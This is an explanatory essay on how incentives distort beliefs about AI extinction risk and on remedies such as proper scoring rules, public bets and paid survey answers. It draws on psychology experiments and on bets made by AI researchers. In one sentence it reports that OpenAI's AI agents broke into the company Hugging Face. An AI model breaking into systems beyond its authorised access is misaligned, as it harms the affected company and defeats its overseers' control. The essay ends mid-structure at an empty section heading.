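# Institutional remedies for incentive-distorted belief about AI risk

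## How incentives distort belief about AI risk and where a remedy can act

Many of the people who estimate how dangerous AI is stand to gain or lose from the answer. Engineers at AI companies hold shares in their employers. Researchers at safety organisations depend on grants from funders who fear the technology, and a professor who has spent ten years calling that fear science fiction would lose standing by changing position. The disagreement is widest over existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Institutional remedies try to correct for these pressures by changing what people gain from their answers, or who gets to answer, instead of asking everyone to be more honest. Examples include bets, anonymous surveys, and rules that stop a study's sponsor from influencing its findings.

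Most of these proposals rest on a finding from psychology called motivated reasoning. People often reach a conclusion partly because they want it to be true or gain from it, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews the experiments and describes how this works. A person who wants a certain conclusion searches memory for facts and rules that support it, and tries to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. If the case holds up, they accept the conclusion, and if not, they often give it up. They don't notice that they consulted only part of what they know, or that they might have argued the opposite just as well if they had wanted to. The need for a persuasive case probably constrains people less on AI risk, where direct evidence is thin and respectable arguments exist for almost any estimate.

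Kunda also records an objection that critics raised in the 1970s: people may reach self-serving conclusions simply because their earlier beliefs made those conclusions plausible, not because they wanted them to be true. The same could happen at AI companies, since someone who already thought the technology was manageable is more likely to take a job building it and would not need to own shares to keep thinking so.

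### Three faults in one estimate

Suppose an engineer named Petra works for a company that is about to go public, which will make her shares worth $3 million. The company asks its staff to estimate the probability that its systems will cause a catastrophe within ten years. All the evidence anyone could gather would support an answer of 20%.

The existing studies support only 10%. The company paid for tests of the hazards it expected to handle well, and the colleague who worried most resigned before the review. This is skewed evidence, which results from which studies get done, who gets hired and who gets a hearing. Petra reads the available evidence, remembers the tests that went well, finds flaws in the ones that did not, and comes to believe 4%. She now holds a distorted belief, meaning a sincere belief that an incentive has pushed away from what the evidence supports. She then writes 1%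 on the form, which her manager will see. This is an insincere report, a statement that differs from what the speaker believes.

If Petra's name is taken off the form, she may write 4%, which is more honest but still far too low. If she reasons impartially about the studies she has, she reaches 10%. Honesty and careful reasoning can't get her to 20%, because nobody has run the missing tests. If an outside body runs them but Petra keeps her shares and her manager, she can explain away the new results as she did the old ones and still write 1%.

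Impartial reasoning is also hard to induce. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they were told this before seeing the information. Petra has been reading about AI for years, so telling her now may come too late. Unlike Petra, the subjects also had no conclusion they preferred.

Incentives can also make estimates of the risk too high. If Petra worked at a nonprofit whose donors worry about extinction, each step could raise her estimate. Grants would go to studies of danger, she would read those studies generously, and she would round up among alarmed colleagues. The same can happen inside an AI company if her team admires people who are alarmed. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a correct estimate does not prove that the process behind it was sound.

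### What each side stands to lose

The largest sums belong to people at the companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees will become millionaires as they sell their stock, but that many cannot sell or give away most of it until the spring. Until then, their wealth moves with the share price. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, $112 billion at the offering price. This changes who benefits from a high share price, but the value of the gift still depends on that price.

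Some people who play down the danger have comparable stakes. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown. The blog post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and says he is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. For academics and writers, the stake is more often reputation. That stake is worth less money, but unlike stock, it has no vesting date after which the pressure lifts.

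Safety organisations have mixed incentives. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its own AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, is funded by a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. An organisation like Redwood therefore has a reason to find danger, since its mission depends on it, and an indirect reason to hope that AI shares stay high. The net effect of these pressures is hard to determine.

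### The dispute over motives in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had left Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Within a week of the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

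Much of the reply concerned motives. President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and efforts to restrain AI a "SICK conspiracy". His adviser David Sacks had already spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggesting that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop". *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes a related charge about who pays for the warnings. On the left, Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are advertising the importance of their work and drawing attention away from harm that AI already does.

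People on the other side explained the backlash in the same way. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 tweets and traced much of the campaign against safety advocates to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He concedes that safety groups are also well funded, and he found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties. His tally is decent evidence of who was loudest, but weaker evidence of coordination. Eleven days later, Talking Points Memo asked the same question about safety advocates in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* Both sides also made the charge of distraction. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported that critics saw the administration's attack on effective altruism, a charity movement many of whose members worry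 about AI, as a distraction from public concern about the technology.

Both camps have money. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) puts spending by safety groups and donors at $48 million in the 2026 election cycle. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by technology executives and investors, still held more than $31 million at the end of the second quarter. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to the committee, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

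Alexander gives the fullest rebuttal of the theory that warnings about AI risk are a corporate plot. Critics, he says, accuse the companies of trying to hype their product, distract from present harms, and win rules that shut out competitors. He replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried (he cites a survey of AI researchers), that Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and that such a plot would be very stupid. He also points to people who made sacrifices for their views, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

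This is good evidence against one of the three faults, since people who risk millions to say something probably believe it. It is weaker evidence against the other two. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the physicist and writer Ball accuses the industry of cultivating a myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. Forfeiting share options doesn't rebut that charge, because a distorted belief can be sincere. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, grants that Coxon's fears are heartfelt but objects that he held them before any AI company hired him. If that is common, insiders' alarm is skewed evidence, because it partly reflects who applies for the jobs. But it also helps Coxon's case, since his salary can't have caused a worry he already had.

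### Why a motive does not settle the question

Suppose a listener thinks Amodei would issue his warning with 90% probability if the danger were real and with 30% probability if it were not. Hearing the warning should then triple the listener's odds that the danger is real. If the listener later learns that warnings help to sell shares, and decides that Amodei would have issued this one with 90% probability either way, the warning no longer provides any evidence, and the odds return to what they were before he spoke. They would fall further only if the listener thought Amodei was more likely to warn when the danger was absent than when it was real, which is implausible.

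Exposing someone's motive for making a claim removes a reason to believe the claim, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite. If both sides' motives are exposed, only evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either side is left.

These accusations are also weak because the same motive can explain opposite claims. Owning shares in an AI company can explain why an executive calls AI safe (to keep regulators away) or deadly (to make it sound powerful), so neither statement is evidence that the shares influenced him. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company's more senior people tend to be more concerned, as Constantin reported. Senior people usually know more and own more shares, so either could explain their concern.

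Motives still matter when deciding how much to trust what someone says. The public relies a good deal on what companies say about AI risk because they hold much of the relevant data. Ball is right to complain that few reporters asked where the September numbers came from.

### How to measure accuracy

A record of being right would be a better test than motive. For probabilities, part of that record is calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five will happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

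The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also takes account of how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. In its simplest form it is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Forecasters average it over all the questions that have resolved, meaning those whose outcome is known.

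The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance of an event is q and states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Scoring by the absolute difference between p and the outcome can instead reward misreporting. Someone who believed the chance was 20% would expect a score of 0.32 if they said so and 0.20 if they said zero.

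A proper scoring rule thus discourages insincere reports, provided that the forecaster cares more about the score than about whatever else the answer affects. Petra, who holds $3 million in shares, may not. The rule doesn't directly correct her distorted belief, though it can reveal it once enough questions have resolved.

AI risk offers too few outcomes for scores to reliably identify the better forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen. The first scores 0.04 and the second 0.000001, so the second wins, since lower is better. But if the true chance was 20%, the second forecaster had an 80% chance of winning despite being wrong by a factor of 200. The first forecaster does better on average, with an expected score of 0.16 against about 0.20, because the scores are 0.64 and 0.998 if the catastrophe happens. One outcome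 is far too few to reveal that advantage. Even over 20 separate questions, each with a true chance of 20%, the low forecaster comes out ahead about one time in five. Over 50 such questions, this happens about one time in twenty.

Forecasts of existential catastrophe cannot be scored over 50 such events. Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. If humanity survives until then, a forecast of 10% will have scored 0.01 and a forecast of zero will have scored 0, which is almost no evidence of who judged better. There will be no scores if humanity does not survive. Researchers can ask about nearer events instead, but many of those questions depend on how fast AI improves, so 50 of them carry less information than 50 unrelated ones. It is also uncertain whether skill at predicting next year's models carries over to predicting extinction.

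### What to ask of a remedy

An assessment of any proposed remedy should first identify whether it acts on a fault in the belief, the report or the evidence. A device that makes Petra report her beliefs candidly is useful, but its sponsors should not claim that it makes those beliefs correct.

The next question is whether anyone has measured the remedy's effect on accuracy. Researchers often measure something easier, such as whether people disclosed more, converged in their views or trusted the result. Any of these can improve without the estimates becoming more accurate.

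Bets and scored forecasts need an observable outcome, and for extinction it arrives too late or never. Rules about who funds a study or who picks the auditor can operate without one, but it is then much harder to find out whether they have made anyone's estimate of the risk more accurate.

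## Public bets between named people

A bet makes people pay for overstating what they believe, and outsiders can work out a probability from its odds. Someone who risks *a* dollars to win *b* dollars breaks even on average when their chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is the implied probability. In 2025 two members of the effective altruism movement, Remmelt and Marcus, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt stood to lose $5,000 or win $25,000, so the implied probability of a crash was 5/30, or 16.7%. He put the chance at about 25%, and Marcus, an experienced trader, put it at about 4%.

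Any odds between those two figures would have suited both men. An observer who sees only the stakes can infer that one bettor is probably above 16.7% and the other below it, but not how far. Sometimes the observer can infer almost nothing about one of the bettors. In December 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, bet against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including Nobel-calibre discoveries and Pulitzer-calibre books. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs to be about 91% sure for this to be a good bet, but Marcus could have accepted it while thinking that AI had a 90% chance of success. Marcus and Brundage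 warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both have pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at stake.

### Betting on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on extinction can't pay the person who predicts it. If they are right, nobody is left to pay or collect, and if they are wrong, they lose their stake. Bryan Caplan, an economist who bets often and publicly, gets round this by paying the pessimist first. The pessimist can spend the money before the predicted end, and repays a larger sum if the world is still there on an agreed date.

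Bryan Caplan made his first bet on the end of the world with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth.

Let *p* be Yudkowsky's probability of that ending and *r* the real interest rate, meaning interest after inflation, at which he values future money. He receives $100 and expects to repay $200 with probability 1 − *p*, thirteen years later. If he is risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome, he gains when

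100 > (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³, or *p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

At a zero interest rate, he gains only if *p* is above 50%. At 3% the threshold falls to about 27%, and at about 5.5% any positive probability is enough, because $100 would double in thirteen years at that rate. Readers can therefore infer a minimum for *p* from the bet only if they know his interest rate. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner commented that it looked like an ordinary loan.

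Default also matters, because at an interest rate of 3%, even a lender who is certain the world will survive needs at least a 73% chance of being repaid. One reader thought the most likely failure was that the parties or their heirs would forget the bet or not bother to settle it. Risk aversion hardly matters at $100, but a pessimist who might have to sell a house to repay would want a probability well above the threshold. Another reader complained that the sums were trivial relative to the bettors' incomes. Yudkowsky said the bet did not represent a strong view. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars while Caplan kept winning, and he thought it would be funny to have Caplan's luck on the side of human survival.

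A bet from 2024 involves more money and a nearer date. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he picks. Grilo puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, so he worried mainly about default. Assuming his money would otherwise earn 5% a year, he calculated that he needed to get back at least 60% of the promised sum.

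Doubling the money in under four years takes a real return of about 21% a year, so this bet should reveal more about the pessimist than Yudkowsky's does. But Colbourn had no stable income and could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%. If that was his discount rate, the bet was worth taking if he put the probability of extinction above 29%. He also hoped to more than double his capital if humanity survived, in which case he would profit even if he thought extinction impossible. His other stated reasons were that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more to him than twice as much in 2028, and that he wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said.

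In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) then made his own deal with Colbourn. Caplan would pay $250 now and receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. He noted that he would double his money in under four years instead of the nearly thirteen he had given Yudkowsky. He thought someone worried about AI should find the new bet more attractive than the old one, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected.

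### Bets on economic growth

Bettors can avoid the problem of payment after extinction by choosing an outcome that leaves people alive. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, expects AI to transform the world economy but isn't sure whether for better or worse. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay him $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000, which implies a one-in-six probability of either extreme occurring. Caplan judges the outcome, and neither man pays if either dies first, so Caplan would owe nothing after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

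In August 2026 three people who think explosive growth is plausible, including the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The stakes imply a 20% probability of this. The terms exclude rebounds from recessions and don't count AI systems as people. The bettors put no money in escrow and rely on each other's honour to pay.

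Money is probably worth less to the winner of such a bet if everyone has become much richer. When Caplan bet with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett on whether the world economy would grow 30% in a year by 2043, they set the stakes in shares instead of dollars. Caplan explained in *Explosive Growth Bet* that $2,000 will be a trivial sum by then if Barnett is right. People who expect a boom may want better odds than their beliefs alone would require. A 15% jump in output would show that AI is powerful, but both its admirers and the people who fear it already expect that.

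### Christiano and Yudkowsky look for something to bet on

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to advance fairly smoothly on the way to transforming the world, while Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps. They argued about this at length in 2021. In one transcribed discussion with Cotra and others, they discussed whether single innovations almost always have small effects. They also tried to turn the dispute into a bet. Yudkowsky named events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but found it unsatisfying that Yudkowsky could hardly win until just before the end.

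Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They staked no money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get what Christiano called one bit of "epistemic credit", because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92%, only slightly more than the 84% implied by Yudkowsky's 16%.

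In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had each solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that prediction market traders had considered this unlikely. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. Yudkowsky's forecast received a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's received 0.85, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have received 0.25.

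Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner and think sudden progress more likely. But he also said the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and bore little on whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence even about mathematics, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do. When the result came in, one reader of Christiano's post wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

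### Other AI bets that have come due

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander admits he claimed victory after three months, when he thought three pictures were right. Professional evaluators accepted only one. They accepted two in January 2024, and by June 2025 a newer model had drawn all five correctly. Alexander had an incentive to judge the early pictures generously, and the bet might have been settled wrongly without outside judges, which Karnofsky's bet with Caplan lacks.

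In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus grants that Alexander won on the agreed terms but disputes the larger claim that AI has mastered composition, the building of wholes from parts.

Caplan was wrong about AI much sooner. In early 2023 he bet Barnett that no AI would earn top marks on five of his six most recent economics exams by January 2029. In *AI Bet!*, he reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. Within months OpenAI's GPT-4 got an A on one of those exams. He then tried it on a new exam for a new course. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that it got the highest mark in the class and called it "the real deal". His view of extinction didn't change, and he still scoffed at the idea in the 2026 post about Colbourn. These views are consistent, since an AI that can pass economics exams won't necessarily kill people.

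Barnett and a colleague bet on slow AI progress, wagering that at most one of a list of milestones would be reached by the end of 2025. They conceded early. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett wrote that his forecasts had been too long and that he hadn't noticed that existing trends already implied he would lose.

Remmelt's bet on a crash is nearly over. To win, he needs at least two of three things to happen: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion. Given Anthropic's record listing in November, he has almost certainly lost. The bet between Marcus and Brundage has a year to go. At the end of 2025, Marcus's *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* counted no more than four of their ten tasks as solved, but that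 count is now a year old.

People who bet against fast progress have lost most of these wagers, which is some reason to trust their opponents on the speed of AI. But the bets are few, they all depended on the same run of progress, and none of them tested whether capable AI is dangerous.

### Winning with the wrong theory

In the most famous bet between a pessimist and an optimist, the biologist Paul Ehrlich accepted a challenge from the economist Julian Simon in 1980. Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust the world's resources, while Simon expected human ingenuity to keep making them cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. The real prices of all five fell, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07.

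Metal prices over ten years also depend on recessions, wars and the starting price, so the result was weaker evidence for Simon's theory than many people took it to be. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won more than half of them. Simon may still have been right about resources in the long run, since human welfare improved through most of those decades regardless of the price of copper. If so, the man with the worse theory could easily have won a bet that began in a different year.

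Caplan's own record has similar cases. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016, but as his readers point out, it took so long to leave that he won by about a month. In *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, Henderson (2022) describes betting that college enrolment would fall, partly because students were finding other ways to get credentials. He lost, but said that if he had won, it would have been because colleges closed their campuses in the pandemic.

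An AI bet could go wrong in the same way. If a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips, Moll and Ho would probably win their bet on growth even if MacAskill was right about what AI can do.

### What a refusal to bet reveals

Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks anyone who took the view seriously obviously would. By this reasoning, not betting is a sign that a person's stated belief is insincere.

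The arithmetic doesn't support him for most worried people. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, and is willing to borrow at a real rate of 3%. On an ordinary ten-year loan of $100, they would owe $134. If they had to repay only if the world survives, they should be willing to owe up to $149, or 4.1% a year. A one-in-ten chance of extinction therefore adds about one percentage point to the interest rate they should accept. Few people would rearrange their finances over that, and someone with this view should turn down Caplan's offer of double or nothing in under four years.

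His argument has more force against people who are nearly certain of an early end. For someone who puts the chance at 90% within four years, even repaying five times the sum would be a bargain. But these bets, which would reveal the most, are also the hardest to enforce. The lender has to trust the borrower to repay, and someone that sure of doom has little reason to save for repayment, as a reader of Grilo's post observed. If the lender insists that the money sit in escrow, the pessimist can't spend it and gains nothing from being right. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 but struggled to find a way to guarantee payment, and he had heard that a contract using his house as collateral probably wouldn't hold up in court.

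A person with a decent salary who expects to live only a few more years may have little use for extra money, and may not want to die in debt if they turn out to be wrong. Colbourn had a use for it only because he thought campaigning could prevent the catastrophe. Others could reasonably doubt that another €10,000 would change anything.

Optimists also decline bets. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered Elon Musk a wager on human-level AI, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk didn't reply, but this is weak evidence about his beliefs because the sum is trivial to him. The terms of a bet can also deter people from taking it. The writer Freddie deBoer, a sceptic, offered Alexander a bet that the economy would stay "normal" through February 2029. For deBoer to win, one condition listed in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* is that American unemployment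 be no higher than 18%. Someone could be very afraid of AI and still expect deBoer to win the bet.

Refusing a bet is stronger evidence that someone doubts their own forecast when they have given a specific event a high probability, the bet offers clearly better odds than that probability implies, and payment is secure. Such offers are common for questions about next year's AI models and very rare for extinction.

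### Whether betting makes people more accurate

No study appears to have tested whether public bets make the bettors more accurate, and winning streaks can't show that they do. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when he bet against Barnett, but he chose his opponents and questions, and one of his readers thought his real skill was "finding people to make bad bets".

Christiano's case weakly suggests that preparing a bet can help. He first thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 was out of the question. Within a week, after looking up the problems and the medal thresholds, he had moved to 8%. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he stressed that he had seen no new AI progress in that week. The move was in the right direction but much too small, and he thought his desire to be consistent with his earlier statements had kept his number down. Barnett, however,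 bet money on his list of milestones and still failed to extrapolate the trends until afterward.

A public bet may add a new distortion, because it puts the bettors' reputations at stake. The economist Tyler Cowen, who lost a bet on unemployment to Caplan, complained that the end of a bet becomes a matter of the bettors' relative status, according to a reader who quoted him in a comment on a post by Caplan (2016). Onlookers may also learn little. Michael Vassar, who took the other side of the bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, asked his opponent "how to turn winning these sorts of bets into people actually updating".

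A proper test would randomly assign some forecasters to bet against a named opponent, have others answer the same questions without a stake, and compare the two groups' scores. The closest existing evidence comes from experiments that pay people for correct answers, usually to questions the experimenter can already answer.

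## Paying people for accurate answers

Voters often disagree about facts along party lines. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) describes a 1988 survey taken after unemployment had fallen under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. More than 80% of strong Republicans said it had fallen, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Some of the other strong Democrats may have believed that unemployment had risen, while others may have known it had fallen but not wanted to give Reagan credit. Political scientists have tried to tell these cases apart by paying people for correct answers.

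### Small payments to partisans

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked 419 Democrats and Republicans factual questions in an online survey in October 2008. For a random half of them, each correct answer earned an entry, worth about 17 cents, in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers scored answers from 0 (most Republican) to 1 (most Democratic). On the eight questions where the parties clearly differed, the average gap between them was 0.118 without payment and 0.053 with it, a fall of 55%.

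Their second experiment, in 2012, used 795 partisans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Paying between 10 cents and $1 for a correct answer cut the gap between the parties' answers by 60%, from 0.145 to 0.058. Another group could also answer "don't know" and receive between a fifth and a third of the payment for a correct answer. Their gap was 0.028, 80% smaller than without payment. On a question about the change in unemployment under George W. Bush, this would mean the parties' answers differed by 0.9 percentage points without payment, 0.4 with payment for correct answers, and 0.2 with payment for "don't know" as well.

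Prior and colleagues got similar results from two national surveys, of 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. They offered $1 or $2 per correct answer and measured bias as the share of errors that flattered the respondent's party minus the share that embarrassed it. Payment reduced this bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points. In 2008 they also tried asking people, without payment, to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 9.9 points with neither treatment, 3.8 with money and 3.4 with the request.

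The appeal raised the share of correct answers only from 33.2% to 33.5%, although it costs nothing and looks as good as money. People made fewer errors that favored their party and more that went against it, so a group can look much fairer after a treatment like this without being better informed. Paying people did slightly better, raising correct answers from 32.3% to 36.5% across the two surveys.

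### Revealing a belief or changing it

Payment might make answers more accurate because people already know the unwelcome answer and now have a reason to give it. In that case, it corrects an insincere report. Or people might normally settle for the first answer that suits them, and payment makes them think harder. It would then correct a distorted belief, at least while the money is on offer.

Bullock and colleagues use a simple model to show what payment can reveal. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a Democrat thinks the one that flatters her party has probability *p* of being right. She values any answer at its probability of being right, multiplied by 1 + *I*, where *I* is the payment. She also gets a pleasure worth *c* from cheering for her party. The flattering answer is then worth (1 + *I*)*p* + *c* to her and the other is worth (1 + *I*)(1 − *p*), so she gives the flattering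 one whenever

*c* ≥ (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*).

If *p* is 30%, she cheers without payment when the pleasure is worth at least 0.4. A payment of 1 raises that threshold to 0.8. But if *p* is 50%, the threshold is zero however much the experimenter pays, because she has no better answer to switch to. A gap that remains when people are paid therefore doesn't prove that the two parties believe different things. Some people may have no idea which answer is right and cheer because doing so doesn't lower their expected payment.

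This is why Bullock and colleagues paid one group for answering "don't know", and 48% of that group's answers were "don't know". Respondents answered with a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess had roughly a one-in-five chance of being right. Even when "don't know" paid only a fifth as much as a correct answer, respondents chose it 46% of the time. Bullock and colleagues infer that these respondents knew almost nothing about the answer and were aware of it, but some may have known a little more and preferred a certain payment to a gamble.

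The extra narrowing also depends on how they scored "don't know" answers. They gave every "don't know" on a question the same position on the scale, regardless of the respondent's party. If 48% of answers move to that position and the rest stay where they were, a gap of 0.058 shrinks to 0.030, very close to the 0.028 they found. So the people who still gave an answer probably disagreed about as much as before.

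Payment probably didn't give people new information. Respondents had little time to look anything up, and in the 2008 experiment payment did not improve their answers to obscure questions that Bullock and colleagues had included to catch cheating. Prior and colleagues found that money and the appeal reduced bias only among people who knew a lot about politics. This would be expected if those people had been withholding facts, but also if they had tried harder to remember, since they had more to recall. Prior and colleagues think both happened. A better test would ask the same people the same questions a few weeks later without payment, to see whether the better answers last, as they should if the money had changed people's beliefs.

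### Wishful thinking under a bonus

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested belief more directly, in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 participants in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock. Their answers had no effect on the shock, so participants did best by reporting what they saw. They were still about four percentage points less accurate when the pattern signaled a possible shock. Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. Across the first four experiments, participants correctly identified harmless patterns an average of 78.1% of the time and threatening patterns 69.8% of the time.

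Engelmann and colleagues expected people to trade comfort against money. In their model, the amount of wishful thinking is

2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ),

where *Z* is the harm they fear, *q* its probability after a threatening pattern, σ the weight they give to dread, *M* the prize for accuracy and λ the mental cost of fooling themselves, which is higher when the evidence is clear. A larger prize should reduce wishful thinking and a larger threat should increase it. The second experiment, with 221 people online, found little sign of either. Raising the bonus from 10p to £8 left wishful thinking at about 17 points. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 added 2.7 points, which could easily be chance.

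None of the first three experiments found an effect of the bonus, although people took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder when it was large. The bonuses were small in practice, because the £8 depended on one random trial out of up to about 48, making each correct answer worth perhaps 17p. But Engelmann and colleagues also cite earlier work in which payments of up to $50 did not correct football fans' overoptimism about their own team.

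In the fourth experiment, 407 people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which was long enough to count them. The larger bonus made people slightly more accurate but did not clearly reduce wishful thinking overall. It did reduce it among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking. This evidence is weaker than the main results because participants chose whether to count and reported it afterwards, but it suggests that payment helps when people can use the extra effort to get better evidence. An engineer estimating how often a model breaks a rule can read more test logs, but she would soon run out of comparable evidence if she were estimating the chance of extinction.

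In the fifth experiment, people who could lose money were about 14 points less accurate on the patterns that would cost them, but people who could win money were, if anything, slightly pessimistic. Holding shares may therefore distort belief more once someone thinks of the money as already theirs. Fear of catastrophe could also produce wishful thinking in people who own no shares.

### Forgetting bad news

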